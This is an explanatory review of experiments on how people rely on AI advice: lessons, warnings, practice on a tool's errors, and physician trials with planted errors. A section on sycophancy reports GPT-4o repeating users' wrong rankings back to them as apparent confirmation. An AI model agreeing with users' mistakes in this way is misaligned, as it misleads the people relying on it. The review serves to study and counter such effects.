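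More reliance was the right response here. When students followed correct advice to turn, the ships passed about 61 pixels apart, compared with 32 when they rejected it. People can underrely on an aid because they misunderstand what it ignores, and correcting that misunderstanding should make them rely on it more.

The explanation may have made students more willing to follow the aid without making them much better at judging its advice. They accepted 68% of its wrong advice, down from 85% in the earlier experiment, so overreliance also fell. But they accepted only slightly more of its correct advice (72%), which gives a d′ of only about 0.1. The figures for wrong advice are also unstable because each student saw only four errors.

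The comparison with the earlier experiment is weak evidence for the explanation. Pharmer and colleagues did not randomly assign students to receive the explanation, and they changed the aid's calculation and the scoring at the same time. The baseline is also unclear, because they report the earlier acceptance rate for left turns as 48% in the results section but 63% in the introduction, and there was no improvement over 63%. They also contradict themselves about safety. In the abstract they say that the explanation led to better performance, but in the general discussion they say that the ships kept about the same distance as in the earlier experiment. They suggest that this may be because the aid was only slightly better than an unaided person.

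In a further experiment with 56 students, everyone received the explanation and half also saw the aid's percentage confidence in each recommendation. The percentages were informative, since the aid was never wrong on easy problems but wrong on 41% of the hard ones. They still made no significant difference. Students who saw them accepted 76% of correct advice and 61% of wrong advice, compared with 75% and 51% for the others. Both groups followed the aid less on hard problems (64% of the time) than on easy ones (81%), probably because they had learned from the score after each trial where it failed. Some of this caution was useful, but they also seem to have rejected more correct advice on hard problems.

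## Tests of short lessons about how AI works and fails

Students in the simulator experiments learned by working with an aid, in some cases for hours. Schools and employers more often have time for a text, a few videos or a single workshop on how AI works and fails. Researchers have tested several such lessons, but only a few of the tests measured how much wrong advice people accepted afterwards. In the best documented of these, the lesson did not significantly reduce overreliance, and pupils who had read it rejected more correct advice.

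### A text on the limits of ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned Estonian pupils in their final year of school to read one of two texts online. The control group read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The lesson group read the same introduction, then an explanation of how ChatGPT works (it predicts the next word), advice on writing prompts, and a list of weaknesses illustrated with screenshots of real mistakes. The weaknesses included poor reasoning about the physical world, errors in mathematics and logic, invented facts and social bias. The lesson group also learned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong, and read advice to ask several times, ask for the reasoning and verify facts elsewhere. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading,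 compared with 0.9 minutes in the control group.

Everyone then worked on eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for grades 7 and 8. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Pupils could use the GPT-4o answer or choose from four others, with no time limit.

| | Lesson (19 pupils) | Control (17 pupils) |
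|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| d′ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| c | −0.15 | −0.51 |

Puppart and Aru report the first two rows, and the formulas for d′ and c give the other two. Across both groups, pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The lesson group accepted about 7 percentage points fewer than the control group, but the difference was not significant on Welch's t-test, which compares two averages (p = .236, or about .47 if the test also allows for the lesson increasing acceptance of wrong answers). The 18-point difference in underreliance was significant on a standard t-test (p = .025).

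The experiment had only 36 pupils, too few to show that the lesson was useless. Judging by the spread of the scores, the true effect on overreliance could be anything from a reduction of 27 points to an increase of 13. Researchers would need around 500 pupils to reliably detect a reduction of 7 points. The rise in underreliance could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 33 points, and it may be a chance finding, because Puppart and Aru tested several outcomes.

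The exclusions probably favoured the lesson, yet it still didn't clearly help. Of the 42 pupils who finished, the researchers dropped five who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds and one who had rushed through the whole questionnaire. The 30-second rule applied only to the lesson, so the lesson group lost its most careless readers while the control group kept theirs.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made pupils averse to ChatGPT in general, because an aversion should also have reduced overreliance. But overreliance fell a little, and with so few pupils a modest general aversion would produce similar results. The lesson group's criterion (c) was closer to neutral and its d′ was lower, which is the pattern of general scepticism. Decision times also fit this. Pupils who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), which Puppart and Aru link to quick,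 effortless thinking as a cause of overreliance. But pupils who took longer over right answers rejected more of them (0.35), so slower pupils may have been less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

Some of the measured underreliance may have come from pupils who enjoyed puzzles and wanted to solve them alone, rather than from distrust of ChatGPT. These pupils had to decline ChatGPT's answer, which counted as underreliance if the answer was right. They then couldn't choose the right answer, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's suggestion from the list to discourage people from declining automatically. The lesson may have made pupils keener to work things out for themselves.

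Pupils rejected wrong advice 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times (32%), not much better than picking one of the four options at random. Many probably accepted wrong answers because they couldn't solve the puzzle, and a lesson about AI would not change that. However, some errors were visible without solving the puzzle. In one puzzle, four people were aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, and ChatGPT's solution included someone aged 6. In another, ChatGPT concluded that an object weighed −200 grams. More than half of the pupils accepted each of these answers.

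Pupils who had read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not significantly better informed about its limits. Puppart and Aru suggest that pupils may already have known about these limits. If so, pupils in both groups accepted wrong answers despite knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes, much like the undergraduates in Skitka's simulator.

### A workshop for French pupils

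The results of a longer lesson look more encouraging. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at one French school a two-hour workshop. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why they can be wrong, and discussed common problems in the models' answers. They then practised in small groups on tasks unrelated to the later test. Given a goal and a prompt, they predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if necessary.

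Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, as did pupils who had not attended the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half the prompts were well specified, and half left out important information, so the chatbot would probably give an incomplete or generic answer. Pupils didn't know this. For each problem, they used the suggested prompt or wrote their own, judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct, asked follow-up questions if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

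Pupils trained in the workshop accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts, compared with 66.7% for untrained pupils. The two groups accepted similar shares of the good prompts (74.4% and 79.2%). When trained pupils accepted a vague prompt, they asked follow-up questions 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for untrained pupils. Their judgments of whether the chatbot was right also depended more on the quality of the prompt. Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for untrained pupils.

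The workshop may not have caused all of these differences. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not individual pupils at random, and they acknowledge that one group may have been better at science from the start. Also, 27 pupils who had attended the workshop were absent from the test, and the researchers excluded 19 others who had not finished all six problems, which left 76 trained and 40 untrained pupils. If the absent pupils were weaker or less motivated, their absence raised the trained group's results.

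The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Pupils in the same class share teachers and lessons, so their results are not fully independent, but the analyses Clerc and colleagues describe account only for repeated answers from the same pupil. The difference in final scores was significant on a rank-based test (p = .040), but comparing the averages gives a p of about .10. The largest difference was in the follow-up questions, but that comparison includes only pupils who accepted a vague prompt, and the workshop influenced which pupils did.

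Above all, Clerc and colleagues did not measure overreliance. A pupil who accepts a vague prompt may still reject the poor answer that follows. Pupils' judgments of whether answers were correct come closest. But to protect pupils' privacy, the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they couldn't know whether a particular answer that a pupil called correct was wrong. They had confirmed separately that the vague prompts tended to produce poor answers, but that is not enough to calculate what share of wrong answers pupils accepted.

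Pupils' ability to tell good prompts from vague ones, measured as d′ from which prompts they accepted or rejected, was 0.53 in the trained group and 0.28 in the untrained group, but the difference was not significant (p = .15). The workshop may have taught pupils more about what to do with a poor prompt than about how to recognise one. When untrained pupils replaced a good prompt with their own, they got worse answers, by about 4 points out of 20, but trained pupils who did the same did not. Urging pupils to question a chatbot's output or write their own prompts can therefore backfire if they don't know what information a prompt needs.

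### Lessons against a chatbot's tendency to agree

Chatbots can also give wrong advice because they tend to agree with the user, even when the user is mistaken. Researchers call this sycophancy. Someone who tells a chatbot their wrong answer and asks for its opinion may get the same answer back and take it as independent confirmation. A warning to verify the chatbot's advice is of limited use here, because the advice matches what the user already believes.

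Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested a lesson on avoiding chatbot sycophancy. The 60 participants had little experience of chatbots and an average age of 50. They ranked items by their usefulness in imagined survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking, which the researchers compared with one by experts. They did this twice before the lesson and twice after. Everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that covered sycophancy. The 28 people in the control group then got five general guidelines for clear prompts, while the other 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

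GPT-4o recommended more wrong items to participants who had more wrong items in their first ranking, and participants whose errors it repeated ended up with worse final rankings. Compared with the general lesson, the special lesson made GPT-4o less likely to put a wrong item at exactly the same rank as the participant had, but it did not reduce the share of participants' errors that GPT-4o repeated or make final rankings more accurate.

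Koyuturk and colleagues write in their abstract that the lesson improved the AI's advice, but they don't report a test in which the advice became more accurate. Before the lesson, GPT-4o had also matched the order of the trained group's wrong items more closely than the control group's, so part of the later drop may be a return to normal. Everyone got an AI literacy lesson, so the experiment can't show whether such lessons work in general. It compares general advice on prompting with advice aimed at a known weakness. It found no gain in accuracy, but with 60 people it could have missed a modest one.

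### Warnings and calls for scepticism

A warning takes even less time than a lesson. Kupfer and colleagues found that warning people about system errors made them check the dashboard more, but checking is only useful if it leads to better choices. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, picked five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title.

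The warning did not improve participants' choices. In the first task, warned participants opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the control group. In the second task, they spent about twice as long as the control group on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, 32 seconds against 15, but the information that would have exposed the planted errors was on other pages. Both groups picked more than four of the five suitable applicants on average in both tasks, so there was little room for improvement. A harder task might have revealed a benefit, but people told only that errors occur may also spend their extra effort checking the wrong information.

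Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. Participants sorted geometric shapes into categories, or judged whether images were real or AI-generated, with mock advice that got worse for part of the experiment. According to TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, the instruction hardly changed how people used the advice and tended to worsen their performance. Participants noticed the decline without any instruction and trusted the advice less, and their trust did not fully recover when the advice improved. A general call for distrust may add little when people can see the errors themselves, but errors in many real aids are harder to see.

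Other results on warnings are more favourable. Puppart and Aru cite a 2024 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which reminders to verify a language model's information reduced both overreliance and underreliance. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants classified patterns of dark and light cells with a simulated AI system that gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. With the system's help, participants who had read a warning about errors got 32% of these patterns wrong, compared with 35% of those who had not. When they later worked without the system, the warned group still made the same mistake 15% of the time and the unwarned group 24%. People who never had the system's help made it 4% of the time in the first stage and 6% in the second. The warning apparently did little to stop people from accepting wrong advice, but it may have made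 them less likely to learn the system's mistakes.

### Lessons judged by knowledge, trust or intentions

Many lessons look successful because researchers tested only what people knew or felt afterwards. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues ran a randomised trial of an animation and a set of images meant to help people think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions. They analysed answers from 592 Australian adults without a university education. People who had seen either version knew more about ChatGPT and trusted it less than the control group.

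Participants who saw the animation or the images were less willing than the control group to ask ChatGPT risky questions, which would normally need a clinician's interpretation. On a five-point scale, their intention to ask such questions averaged 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 in the control group. Their intention to ask less risky questions did not change, which suggests that the lesson did not just make them wary of ChatGPT in general. However, participants did not have to judge any answers. Avoiding risky questions keeps people from accepting wrong answers to them, but the lesson may not help those who ask anyway, and people do not always act on their intentions.

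*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) summarises a study by Cao and colleagues in which participants watched five three-minute videos that explained AI and contrasted good with problematic uses of ChatGPT. Afterwards they knew more about AI and felt more capable of using it than a control group that spent the same amount of time on something else. Feeling more capable could make people rely on AI more or less, and only a test that included wrong AI advice would show which.

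### Why some lessons may work better than others

Length alone can't explain why the two-hour workshop looks better than the text that Estonian pupils read in about four minutes. According to Puppart and Aru, Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both overreliance and underreliance among university students with a five-minute text. The researchers covered here did not randomly assign people to a long or a short version of the same lesson, and the comparison between the text and the workshop is confounded by differences in the pupils' ages, the tasks and the outcomes. Comparing these lessons with a longer course, such as a 20-hour one for physicians, would have the same problem.

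How people can use the lesson probably matters more. The Estonian pupils learned that ChatGPT is weak at mathematics and logic, and then had to judge its answers to eight puzzles in those subjects. The lesson gave them equal reason to doubt all eight answers, four of which were right. It also said that ChatGPT's errors appear unexpectedly, which gave pupils no way to tell which answers to doubt. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also describe the strengths of AI. Their own lesson began with a list of strengths, but these concerned language tasks, so the list gave pupils no reason to trust ChatGPT's answers to the puzzles.

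Lessons that tell people when an aid is likely to fail may reduce overreliance by helping them judge which advice to doubt. In a 2021 experiment, Chiang and Yin told people that a model performs worse on data unlike those it has seen before, and Puppart and Aru report that this short text significantly reduced overreliance. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) also examined teaching laypeople about machine learning. The health lessons gave people a similar rule by separating risky questions from less risky ones, and intentions changed only for the risky ones. This explanation fits several results, but testing it would require giving one group a rule for recognising likely errors and another only general facts about errors, then comparing how each responds to right and wrong advice.

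Procedures may help where facts don't, but only if people can use them. Two of the three tips given to the Estonian pupils were to ask ChatGPT again and to ask for its reasoning, but they could do neither in the test because they saw only a screenshot. The prompting advice, which took up much of the text, was useless for the same reason. The lesson left out the procedure that would have helped most, comparing the steps of a solution with the conditions in the puzzle. Anyone who did this would have noticed the person aged 6 and the object with a negative weight.

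In the French workshop, pupils practised judging prompts and answers and asking follow-up questions, and the test measured the same skills. The test problems came from a different subject, so some skill may have carried over, but the kind of task was the same. The sycophancy experiment comes closest to a direct test of tailored procedures, because both groups learned to write prompts but only one learned techniques aimed at sycophancy. Neither study shows whether a lesson closer to the task reduces overreliance, because neither varied how close the lesson was to the task while keeping everything else the same.

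The choice of outcome has the most direct support as an explanation, because several researchers measured more than one outcome in the same people. The Estonian pupils felt better informed but were no better at judging ChatGPT's answers, so Puppart and Aru's lesson would have counted as a success if they had asked pupils only how much they had learned. The participants whom Kupfer and colleagues warned rated their own decisions higher but did not choose better. Among the French pupils, answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation with scores on the science problems (r = .01).

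## Experiments that let users practise on a tool's errors

Pupils who had read that ChatGPT makes mistakes still couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong. Since about 2020, computer scientists have tried to teach people where a particular AI system fails. Learners make decisions on selected cases, then find out whether the system was right. Bahner and colleagues' students learned about their aid's missed faults in a similar way, but in the newer experiments an algorithm selects the cases. This practice has made decisions more accurate in some experiments, but its effect on overreliance is much less clear because most of the researchers measured only accuracy.

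### How the method works

Suppose an AI system helps people spot traffic lights in photos taken from a car. A course on its errors takes five steps:

1. Researchers collect photos for which they know the right answer, then record the AI's answers and the answers people give without it.
2. For each photo, they work out whether the AI or the user is more likely to be right.
3. They look for regions, which are groups of similar photos where the same one of the two does better. To measure similarity, they use a model that turns each photo into a list of numbers, with similar photos getting similar numbers.
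4. They pick an example from each region or describe the region in words, such as "photos taken at night".
5. The learner decides on the example, then sees the right answer, the AI's answer and a recommendation to rely on the AI or ignore it in such cases.

A region is worth teaching only if people currently handle it badly. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore calculate the gain from teaching a region N:

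$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \left[\ell_i(\text{habit}) - \ell_i(\text{lesson})\right]$$

In the simplest case, ℓ is 1 for a wrong decision on photo i and 0 for a right one. Suppose users habitually accept the AI's answer on 100 night photos. The AI is wrong on 40 of them, but users would be wrong on only 15 without it. Teaching them to ignore the AI at night then has a gain of 25. If they already ignored it at night, the gain would be zero.

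### Learning the patterns a model uses

An early version of the method taught people which features a model relies on, without covering its errors. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. A simple model got 86.3% of the test reviews right. Some participants read guidelines, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives. Others judged ten example reviews, then saw the right answer, the model's answer and the words that had most influenced it. A further group got both guidelines and examples. The researchers chose the examples at random or with one of two algorithms.

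The 480 participants, 80 in each group, then judged 20 reviews without help. Those who had received a tutorial got about 60% right. Only the groups given guidelines alone or random examples did significantly better than the untrained group, so choosing examples by algorithm rather than at random brought no visible benefit. Participants liked the tutorials much more than these results justify, with 73.8% calling theirs useful, and about 90% in the group given both guidelines and examples.

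All ten examples were reviews that the model had classified correctly. They came from its training data, on which models usually do better than on new cases. Participants therefore never saw the model fail, and Lai and colleagues write that the tutorials didn't establish proper trust in the model's predictions.

In a second experiment, another 480 people received a tutorial, and most also got help from the model while judging. Accuracy rose to about 70% when participants saw the influential words in colours that showed whether each pointed to a fake or a genuine review. Adding the model's prediction made no significant difference. But accepting every prediction would have given about 86% accuracy, so participants who saw the predictions must have rejected many correct ones. Their main problem was underreliance, which a tutorial full of the model's errors could have made worse.

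Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest why the tutorials helped so little. Of the 12 who had seen examples, seven memorised suspicious words such as "Chicago", and all 12 were confused about why the model treated certain words as signs of a fake review. The reviews in the experiment were all of Chicago hotels, and people inventing a stay tended to name the city instead of specific places. As Lai and colleagues point out, the word would mean something different in a review of a New York hotel. Someone who had only memorised it would apply the wrong rule there.

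### Learning when to hand over a case

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, designed a course that teaches people an AI system's strengths and weaknesses. Their algorithm picks the examples one at a time, always adding the one that would prevent the most errors. They proved that it achieves at least 63% of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size, assuming that people apply each lesson only to cases similar enough for it to hold. With simulated learners who behaved this way, four examples raised accuracy on an image-sorting task from 91.0% to 96.3%.

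People learned less reliably in an experiment with 150 crowd workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could press a button to let an AI answer. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 worked through nine examples. After each, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and words typical of similar examples, then wrote down a rule that stayed on screen during the test. A second group learned from examples chosen by another method, and a third received no teaching. Everyone then answered 15 questions, of which the AI would get 8 wrong.

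Mozannar and colleagues did not report overreliance, but it can be estimated from their scores, which rate answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the right answer. The AI alone scored 46.7, or 7 out of 15, so its wrong answers scored zero. The score on the questions participants handed to the AI is therefore the percentage of them that it got right. The last three rows of the table are estimates based on this.

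| | Main teaching group (50) | Members who wrote accurate rules (25) | No teaching (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 62.8 | 57.6 |
| Questions handed to the AI | 55% | 53% | 49% |
| Handed over when the AI was wrong | 51% | 47% | 39% |
| Not handed over when the AI was right | 40% | 39% | 39% |
| d′ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Ibrahim and colleagues count undesirable delegation as overreliance, so handing a question to an AI that will get it wrong qualifies. By this measure, the taught group overrelied more than the untaught group, and it was no less likely to miss out on the AI's right answers. The two groups' overall scores were about the same.

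However, the untaught group saw the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, and the taught group did not. Someone who can compare an answer with the passage may notice that it is wrong without knowing which topics the AI is weak on. The experiment therefore can't show that the teaching increased overreliance, but it does show that nine examples and a written rule were no better than seeing the answer.

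Only 25 of the 50 people in the main teaching group wrote accurate rules, such as that the AI is bad at a certain topic. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Those with accurate rules scored about 9 points higher than the rest, but most of the gap came from the questions they answered themselves (73.9 against 60.6), so they may just have been more careful readers. Even with the right rules in front of them, they let the AI answer nearly half of the questions it got wrong.

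### Rules written by a language model

Half of the learners had failed to find the right rule, so the 2023 method gives people the rules. A large language model describes each region, then revises the description using cases that it wrongly includes or leaves out. People learn the rules in an introductory session called onboarding. Onboarding raised the accuracy of people spotting traffic lights in noisy images with an AI by 5.2%, but it had no effect on people answering multiple-choice questions. Displaying the recommendations during the questions without onboarding made results worse.

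Perhaps users can see at a glance that a photo is dark or blurred, but can't easily recognise the kind of question on which a model fails. Nobody has tested this explanation here. The gain in accuracy doesn't show whether onboarding reduced overreliance, underreliance or both. The result is still stronger evidence than the 2021 experiment because the AI models were real. A similar 2023 experiment by Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of an AI's behaviour, but Mozannar and colleagues note that the models were simulated and the descriptions made up.

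### Meeting errors without being corrected

Experience with an AI aid's errors can do harm if nobody points them out. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments with patterns of dark and light cells in which the aid's advice on one type of pattern was always wrong. Nobody told participants this, and some kept making the same mistake after the researchers switched the aid off.

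Vicente and Matute tested whether a sentence or two at the start could prevent this. In their first experiment, with 175 students, those who had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong followed the wrong advice 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had read neither. Without the aid, the three groups were wrong on the same type of pattern 7%, 13% and 19% of the time, respectively.

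According to the abstract, emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between these two groups was not significant. In the detailed comparisons, the only significant difference was between students told about the 20% error rate and students told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted phase. The warned students rejected correct advice hardly more often, which is encouraging, but they could see the right answer in the pattern itself and so had little reason to doubt correct advice.

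Some of the 198 online participants in the second experiment read a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make errors. They followed about 17% of the wrong advice, compared with 30% for the others. Afterwards, without the aid, they repeated its mistake about 14% of the time, compared with 28%. But in the third experiment, already described among the short lessons, warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly with or without the aid. The researchers still conclude that the warning reduced the copying of errors, because only the unwarned participants did significantly worse afterwards than people who had never used the aid. That is weak evidence of a difference between the warned and unwarned groups.

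In the first experiment, students who were told nothing about the aid's accuracy estimated that 22% of its advice was wrong. Their estimate was closer to the true figure of 17% than those of the other two groups, yet they followed the most wrong advice. They knew roughly how often the aid was wrong but had not linked its errors to one type of pattern. A single corrected example of that pattern might have helped them more than any accuracy percentage, but Vicente and Matute did not test this.

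### Weaknesses of practising on errors

The method works only if the aid's errors form regions that a person can recognise. Mozannar and colleagues simulated an AI for their question-answering task partly because they had first examined a leading model and found only a few small regions of error. As aids improve, their remaining errors may become more scattered. An hour of practice could then cover only a small part of the errors, or teach learners to see patterns that don't exist.

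Finding the regions also takes data that many hospitals and courts don't have. Researchers need cases the model was not trained on, otherwise they will overestimate its accuracy, as the tutorial on hotel reviews illustrates. They also need to know where users go wrong. In simulations by Mozannar and colleagues, learners ended up 16.7 percentage points below the best possible accuracy without any teaching, 13.5 points below when the algorithm taught them without knowing their weaknesses, and 6.4 points below when it knew them. Most of the benefit depended on knowing the users, and a course built on the average user's weaknesses may be wrong for a particular physician.

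Someone also has to know the right answer to each practice case. This is easy for a fake review or an invented citation. But Lai and colleagues note that the outcome of a bail decision may take a long time to appear. Many questions to chatbots also have no single right answer.

What people learn about a tool's errors can go out of date when the developer updates the tool. If a new version no longer fails on night photos, people who learned to ignore it at night will reject good advice, and they may not notice because they never check whether the advice was right. Mozannar and colleagues kept their AI fixed and acknowledge that users must update their understanding of an AI whenever it changes. The trial with vocational students in the AEA RCT Registry avoided the problem by using one version of a language model throughout the training and showing saved answers in the reliance test. An employer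 who buys access to a commercial chatbot usually can't keep the tool unchanged.

The order and choice of examples can also mislead learners. Early failures can make people discount an aid's good advice too, which is why Vicente and Matute kept wrong advice out of the first ten cases. A practice session made up mostly of errors runs this risk. If a seller includes mainly successes, people may instead rely on the aid too much. Mozannar and colleagues warn that fabricated AI answers in the teaching phase could make workers rely on an AI in high-stakes settings.

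Finally, learners took the tests in the same session as the practice. The crowd workers who learned when to hand over questions spent about 20 minutes on the teaching and the test together. The trial with vocational students included delayed tests, but it taught a general procedure for making decisions instead of one tool's errors. People can use such a procedure without knowing where a tool tends to be wrong, and it should remain useful after a software update better than knowledge of specific errors would, but it gives them less idea of which answers to doubt.

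### Deciding before seeing the advice

Employers can also change the interface to make users record their own answer before they see the aid's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) concluded in *To Trust or to Think* that such "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice, can reduce overreliance on AI. The approach requires no labelled cases or knowledge of the aid's weaknesses, and it still works after the aid is updated.

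Whether answering before seeing the aid's advice works better than practice depends on how well people can do the task alone. In the task with patterns of dark and light cells, people working alone rarely made the mistake that the aid recommended. Most people who had to answer first would therefore have noticed a disagreement whenever the aid was wrong, though some might still have accepted its advice. In the task of telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, people got about 60% right after a tutorial and the model got 86%, so when the two disagreed, the model was usually right. Users who stuck to their first answer would have made more mistakes. Knowing where the model fails helps more than answering first in a task like this.

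Deciding first also takes time on every case, including the many in which the aid is right. It may increase underreliance too, since the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets had mostly kept their own wrong answers when the aid was right. The design may work less well for people who enjoy effortful thinking less. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues for the finding that these people are more likely to overrely on AI, and such people may put little effort into a compulsory first answer.

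Combining the two approaches could reduce the burden of deciding first. A radiologist who had practised on a program's errors might need to decide before seeing its advice only on the kinds of scan it reads badly. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to practice, deciding first, both or neither, and giving everyone the same right and wrong advice. The interface would need careful design, since merely displaying recommendations about when to use the AI lowered performance on multiple-choice questions.

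## Trials with physicians trained in AI literacy

Most participants in the studies of simulators, short lessons and practice sessions were students or crowd workers, and some accepted wrong advice because they couldn't solve the task themselves. Physicians usually know enough medicine to recognise a wrong diagnosis if they examine it critically, but this knowledge doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which experience reduced automation bias among radiologists but did not eliminate it. A team at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), led by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, has run three randomised trials with physicians who had all taken a course in AI literacy. The trials included no untrained physicians, so they can't show whether the training works, although some readers have drawn conclusions either way from such trials.

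### The trial with planted errors

The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Between 20 June and 15 August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions. The physicians could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the researchers wanted errors that were subtle but clinically significant, and that trained doctors should be able to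 spot.

The physicians with flawed recommendations did clearly worse:

| | Unaltered advice (22 physicians) | Errors in 3 of 6 cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences are larger than the raw gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points. Even the smallest losses within the intervals, about 8 and 10 points, would matter in a hospital.

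The averages also cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If those errors did not lower accuracy on the other three, the raw gap in top-choice accuracy on the flawed cases was about 29 points (roughly 90% versus 62%). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the flawed advice lowered accuracy on the flawed cases by about 41 points among those who read it.

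These calculations assume that seeing errors did not make the physicians less willing to follow correct advice. A physician who noticed a mistake in the second case may have distrusted correct advice in the fourth, and part of the loss would then be underreliance. Reporting results separately for cases with correct and incorrect advice would distinguish underreliance from overreliance. The errors were also far more frequent than in any tool a hospital would want to use. Physicians at work would see far fewer errors, so they may catch a smaller share of them than the physicians in the trial did.

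### How the researchers scored the diagnoses

For each case, the physicians named three leading diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the single most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Three assessors graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to MedPath, each plausible diagnosis and each correct finding earned 1 point, and each next step earned up to 1 point. The most likely diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the best answer, 9 if it was reasonable and 0 if it was wrong.

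If the assessors counted one supporting and one opposing finding per diagnosis, a perfect answer was worth 30 points, and 18 of these depended on the top choice. The two rows of results in the table are therefore largely the same result. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), an earlier registration from April, gave the top choice only 2 points and the other items up to 2 points each. On the same assumption, the top choice was worth 2 of 23 points.

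The weighting affects the size of the loss. The published averages imply that physicians with flawed advice scored about 7 points lower on everything other than the top choice. With the original weights, the raw gap in the overall score would have been about 8 points instead of 11.6. The researchers probably didn't choose the heavier weighting to improve the result, because MedPath's copy dates from when the trial was still recruiting and already includes it. The heavier weighting is also defensible, since a wrong diagnosis harms a patient more than an incomplete list of findings does. But the 14 points are marks lost on one particular exam, so they aren't a measure of overreliance that can be compared with figures from other experiments.

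### Why the trial can't show whether the course worked

The researchers randomly assigned the errors but not the training, which every physician had to complete before taking part. Physicians who had taken the course still lost a lot of accuracy when the advice was wrong. The trial cannot show whether they would have lost more without the course, because it had no untrained group.

The table below adds three hypothetical groups of untrained physicians to the real result for top-choice accuracy. As a simplifying assumption, these groups do as well as the trained physicians when the advice is good.

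| | Unaltered advice | Flawed advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained physicians (measured) | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points |
| Untrained physicians, if the course helps | 90.5% | 65.5% | 25 points |
| Untrained physicians, if the course does nothing | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points |
| Untrained physicians, if the course backfires | 90.5% | 85.5% | 5 points |

The measured results are compatible with all three imaginary cases. In the first, the course prevented more than 40% of the damage, so a hospital that dropped it because trained physicians still make mistakes would harm its patients. The third is plausible because a course that teaches physicians to write good prompts could also make them consult the AI more often and more confidently.

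Some accounts misinterpret the trial. The newsletter AI-Rx concluded, "This isn't an education problem. It's a neurobiology problem." It also attributed the 14-point loss to "AI exposure", as if the control group had worked without AI. Both groups had ChatGPT-4o, and the planted errors caused the loss. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) accurately cites the trial for the claim that AI-literacy training "did not eliminate" automation bias, but readers could easily take this to mean that the trial found little difference between physicians with and without training, a comparison it did not make.

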